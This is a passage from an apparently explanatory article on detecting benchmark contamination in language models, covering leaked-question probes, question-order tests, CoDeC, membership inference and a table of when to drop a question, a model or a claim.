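ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the average includes WinoGrande, which accounts for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3.

The Anti-Hack score is a lower limit because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked question if it had not seen it. Removing the leaked questions from the total gives a very different result. The last column below is derived from the published figures.

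| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% |
| MMLU | 86.9% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

On OpenBookQA, 73 of the 500 questions had not leaked, and ERNIE answered 71 of them correctly. Its original score may therefore be about right, although it may also have memorised questions that it did not write out. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full test, so ERNIE's lead disappears once the leaked questions are removed.

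Removing leaked questions can also skew the score, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. The tester should report both adjusted scores.

### What a low count can miss

Strict matching makes each match convincing but misses many leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with partly different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1% count as leaked, because the solution also has to match.

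A leaked trivia question can go undetected in the same way. A model that trained on a paraphrase of the question may write out that paraphrase, and the program will find no match.

The method probably works best when the training data contained the test file in its original order, because each question is then followed by the next one in the file. A question that somebody copied alone onto a quiz page has no fixed successor, and the model may never write it out after an unrelated question. The paper warns that a rate of zero does not show that the training data were clean.

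Post-trained models are also harder to test this way because developers train them to stop after answering. For one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the researchers repeated a different test by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, looking for grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. While the model solved the tasks, its output included such rules in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers made the model begin its reasoning by listing its instructions, its output included hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks.

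One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weaker evidence of a leak than a copied misspelling, because a model that knows music might suggest conventional ranges without having seen the test. These counts also came from an automatic judge.

### Can a model recite text it never trained on?

A model that can recite a passage was not necessarily trained on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch. They looked for 50-token passages that a model could finish exactly when given the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model could still finish about 40% of them.

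When the researchers instead deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. They searched the training data for a random selection of the passages that survived deletion and found near-copies of every one. After the strictest deletion, most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. In a replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that much of the text its model had memorised was software licences and other boilerplate.

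In a second experiment, the researchers trained existing models on altered copies of a recent text that the models could not have seen. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model could then reproduce the original word for word, without ever training on an intact copy. A dishonest developer could use this trick to train on a test and still pass a search for matching text.

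These results cast more doubt on the claim that a particular file was in the training data than on the claim that a question leaked. A near-copy of a question with its answer already counts as exposure, so a tester does not need to know whether the copy was exact. Liu's (2025) slide presentation of the work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, still describes completion as strong evidence of training.

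Coincidence is the more serious problem for factual tests. "What is the capital of Australia?" is short and obvious, and a model writing trivia could produce it with the right answer without having seen any test. Some of the TriviaQA matches may be coincidences. A tester can estimate how often this happens by running the same probe with unpublished questions and counting how many the model writes out.

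ERNIE's results on OpenBookQA and HumanEval cannot be a coincidence. The model wrote long questions in the order of the test file, with the right options and even a copied spelling mistake.

### The order of the questions

The remaining methods need token probabilities. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability a model assigns to a test's questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to random orders. If the model has never seen the test and the order carries no information, every order should be equally likely to get the highest probability. A model that memorised the file will tend to assign a higher probability to the published order.

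If a tester compares the published order with 999 random ones, the chance that the model gives the published order the highest probability without a leak is 1 in 1,000. The paper reports that the method could detect a leaked test of only 1,000 items in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, even when the test appeared just a few times in the training data. It found little sign of widespread contamination in four models of that period.

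*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, used the same method and the same threshold of 1 in 1,000 on small open models. It found leaks in all of them except the base version of Gemma.

The calculation fails if the published order is meaningful. Reading tests often keep questions about the same passage together, and a model will assign that order a higher probability than a random one even if it has never seen the test. The 600 questions in the running example would have the same problem if the tester published them in date order, with the two questions about each event side by side. Shuffling the questions at random before publication solves this.

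The method cannot show which questions leaked. It may also miss a leak if the training data contained the questions in a different order.

### CoDeC: whether examples help or hurt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use another signal. Examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help a model predict the next item, because they show its style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, the examples add little and can disturb the memorised sequence. The method, called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), has four steps:

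1. Measure the model's average log probability per token on an item.
2. Put one or more other items from the same dataset before it, and measure again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second. A negative result means that the examples reduced the model's confidence.
4. Repeat this for every item. The score is the share of items with a negative result.

For example, if the average for the BSkyB question with its answer is −2.1 alone and −1.8 after another question, the difference is +0.3 and the item does not count towards the score. If the average rises for 540 of 600 items, the score is 10%. About 100 items are enough for a stable result.

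The researchers tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. They measured its accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dataset from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. CoDeC reached 0.999, while scoring each dataset by how well the model predicted it reached 0.757.

Scores on most unseen datasets were below 20%, but some reached 60%. The researchers treat a score as a warning if it is above 80% or far above other models' scores on the same dataset. Most of the more than 40 recent models scored well below 80% on common tests.

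A high score does not prove that a model trained on the test itself. When the researchers trained a model on questions from MMLU, its score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. A model trained only on TriviaQA's training questions, which is legitimate, might therefore look contaminated on the test questions.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text and classifies it as a member of the training data if the prediction is better than a set threshold.

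Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, so other versions try to correct for this. One divides the model's score by the text's compressed size, one uses only the least probable tokens, and one subtracts a second model's score.

For ordinary pretraining text, these detectors are barely better than chance. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five of them on Pythia, whose training data are public. The AUC was below 0.6 for almost every type of text. They suggest this is because a model usually trains on each text only about once, and because unseen texts share many phrases with seen ones. The detectors also nearly always missed a training text after the researchers replaced a single token with a random one, so they would probably miss a reworded question.

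### Detectors that recognise the date

Earlier studies had reported much better results, largely because of how they chose their texts. WikiMIA, a common test, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. These labels are correct for any model trained in between. But a page from 2023 also mentions people, products and events that were absent from the model's training data. This makes the page harder for the model to predict, so the detector can succeed by recognising the period.

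Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.579 for the largest Pythia model when the seen and unseen Wikipedia texts came from the same period. The AUC rose to 0.796 when they replaced the unseen texts with pages from August 2023 or later.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested programs that looked only at the texts, without using the model. These programs beat the best published detectors on all eight datasets tested. On WikiMIA, with 5% of the unseen pages wrongly classed as members, the best published detector found 43.2% of the members. A program that only looked for dates in the text found 52.3%, and one that looked at which words appeared found 94.7%. Wording differed even between papers written a month apart. The term "GPT-4" and a conference template name were about 25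 times more common in papers from March 2023 than in those from February.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) shows most directly that detectors can separate two sets of text even when the model trained on neither. The detectors distinguished pages written after 2023 from Wikipedia text that developers had held back from training.

Similarly, if a tester compared TriviaQA with the 600 questions about autumn 2026, the older questions would look more familiar even if the model had seen neither set. Treating that familiarity as proof of a leak would be the same mistake as attributing every fall in scores at the cutoff to leaks.

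CoDeC's main result is open to this objection too, because its unseen datasets date from after the models' cutoffs. Its other experiments are more reassuring. Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on a chosen dataset, and the score for that dataset rose above 90% each time, even though the date of the text had not changed.

### Have newer detectors solved the problem?

Later research has used cleaner tests and found modest results at best. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a version of each model saved partway through training, then used text it had already trained on as members and text from later in training as non-members. Developers shuffle the training data, so the two groups have the same mix of dates and subjects. None of the six detectors did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

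*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger signal in the newer OLMo 2 models. The researchers matched seen and unseen texts by wording, and by date and quality where they could. The best detectors had an average AUC of 0.68, and carefully selected mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

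*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) takes the most compute-intensive approach, training many comparison models with and without the texts in question. It reports a real but weak signal: the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, though it improved when models trained on the same text several times. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026), which tries to show that a dataset was absent from training, also attributes the earlier successes to differences in the texts' dates.

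An AUC of 0.68 is far too low for judging single questions. Suppose 30 of 600 questions leaked, the detector's scores for leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, and the tester accepts false alarms on 5% of the clean questions. The detector would flag about 5 leaked questions and 28 clean ones. Trivia questions would probably be even harder to classify, because they are much shorter than the texts in *OLMo-Detect*, where even the arithmetic problems averaged about 200 tokens.

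*Excess Separability* points out that combining many questions works better. Suppose a detector has an AUC of only 0.55, which corresponds to an average difference of 0.18 standard deviations between seen and unseen texts. With 600 texts in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so the difference is about three times its standard error.

The comparison group must still match in date, subject and style. In the running example, the private versions of the 600 questions would meet this requirement if the tester chose at random which versions to publish. If a later model then predicts the published versions better on average, the date cannot be the reason.

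### When to drop a question, a model or a claim

| Result | What to drop |
|---|---|
| The model writes out a distinctive question and its answer, with no part of either in the prompt | The question, for every model |
| The model writes out much of the test, or long runs of it in order | That model's score on that test |
| The published order is significantly more probable, although the tester had shuffled the file | The claim that the score measures only stored knowledge |
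| The CoDeC score is above 80% and far above that of other models | The same claim, until the model has answered new private questions |
| The model completes a short question from its first part | Nothing without further evidence |
| A membership detector flags one question | Nothing |
| No method finds a leak | Any claim that the test is therefore clean |

A leaked question should be removed for every model, even if only one model recited it. Otherwise the models would answer different questions, and their scores would no longer be comparable.

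There is no accepted limit on leaked questions for dropping a model, so the tester should set one before running the probe. One option is to compare the possible effect of the leaks with the test's margin of error. If a model knows half the facts and has memorised a random 8% of 600 questions, its expected score rises by 4 points, which is about equal to the margin of error on either side. A larger leak could change the score more than chance would. The limit should apply to each test separately. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score can't be used to measure what it knows, but the probe gives no reason to discard its TriviaQA score.

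Rankings need a separate check. If the probe has found most of the leaks, each model's score has a range, from the score with leaked questions marked wrong to the original score. ERNIE's range, 68.55 to 85.17, includes the ranges of all three other models, so its first place means little. The ranges for Hy3 and DeepSeek do not overlap, and Hy3 leads DeepSeek by about two points on either score.
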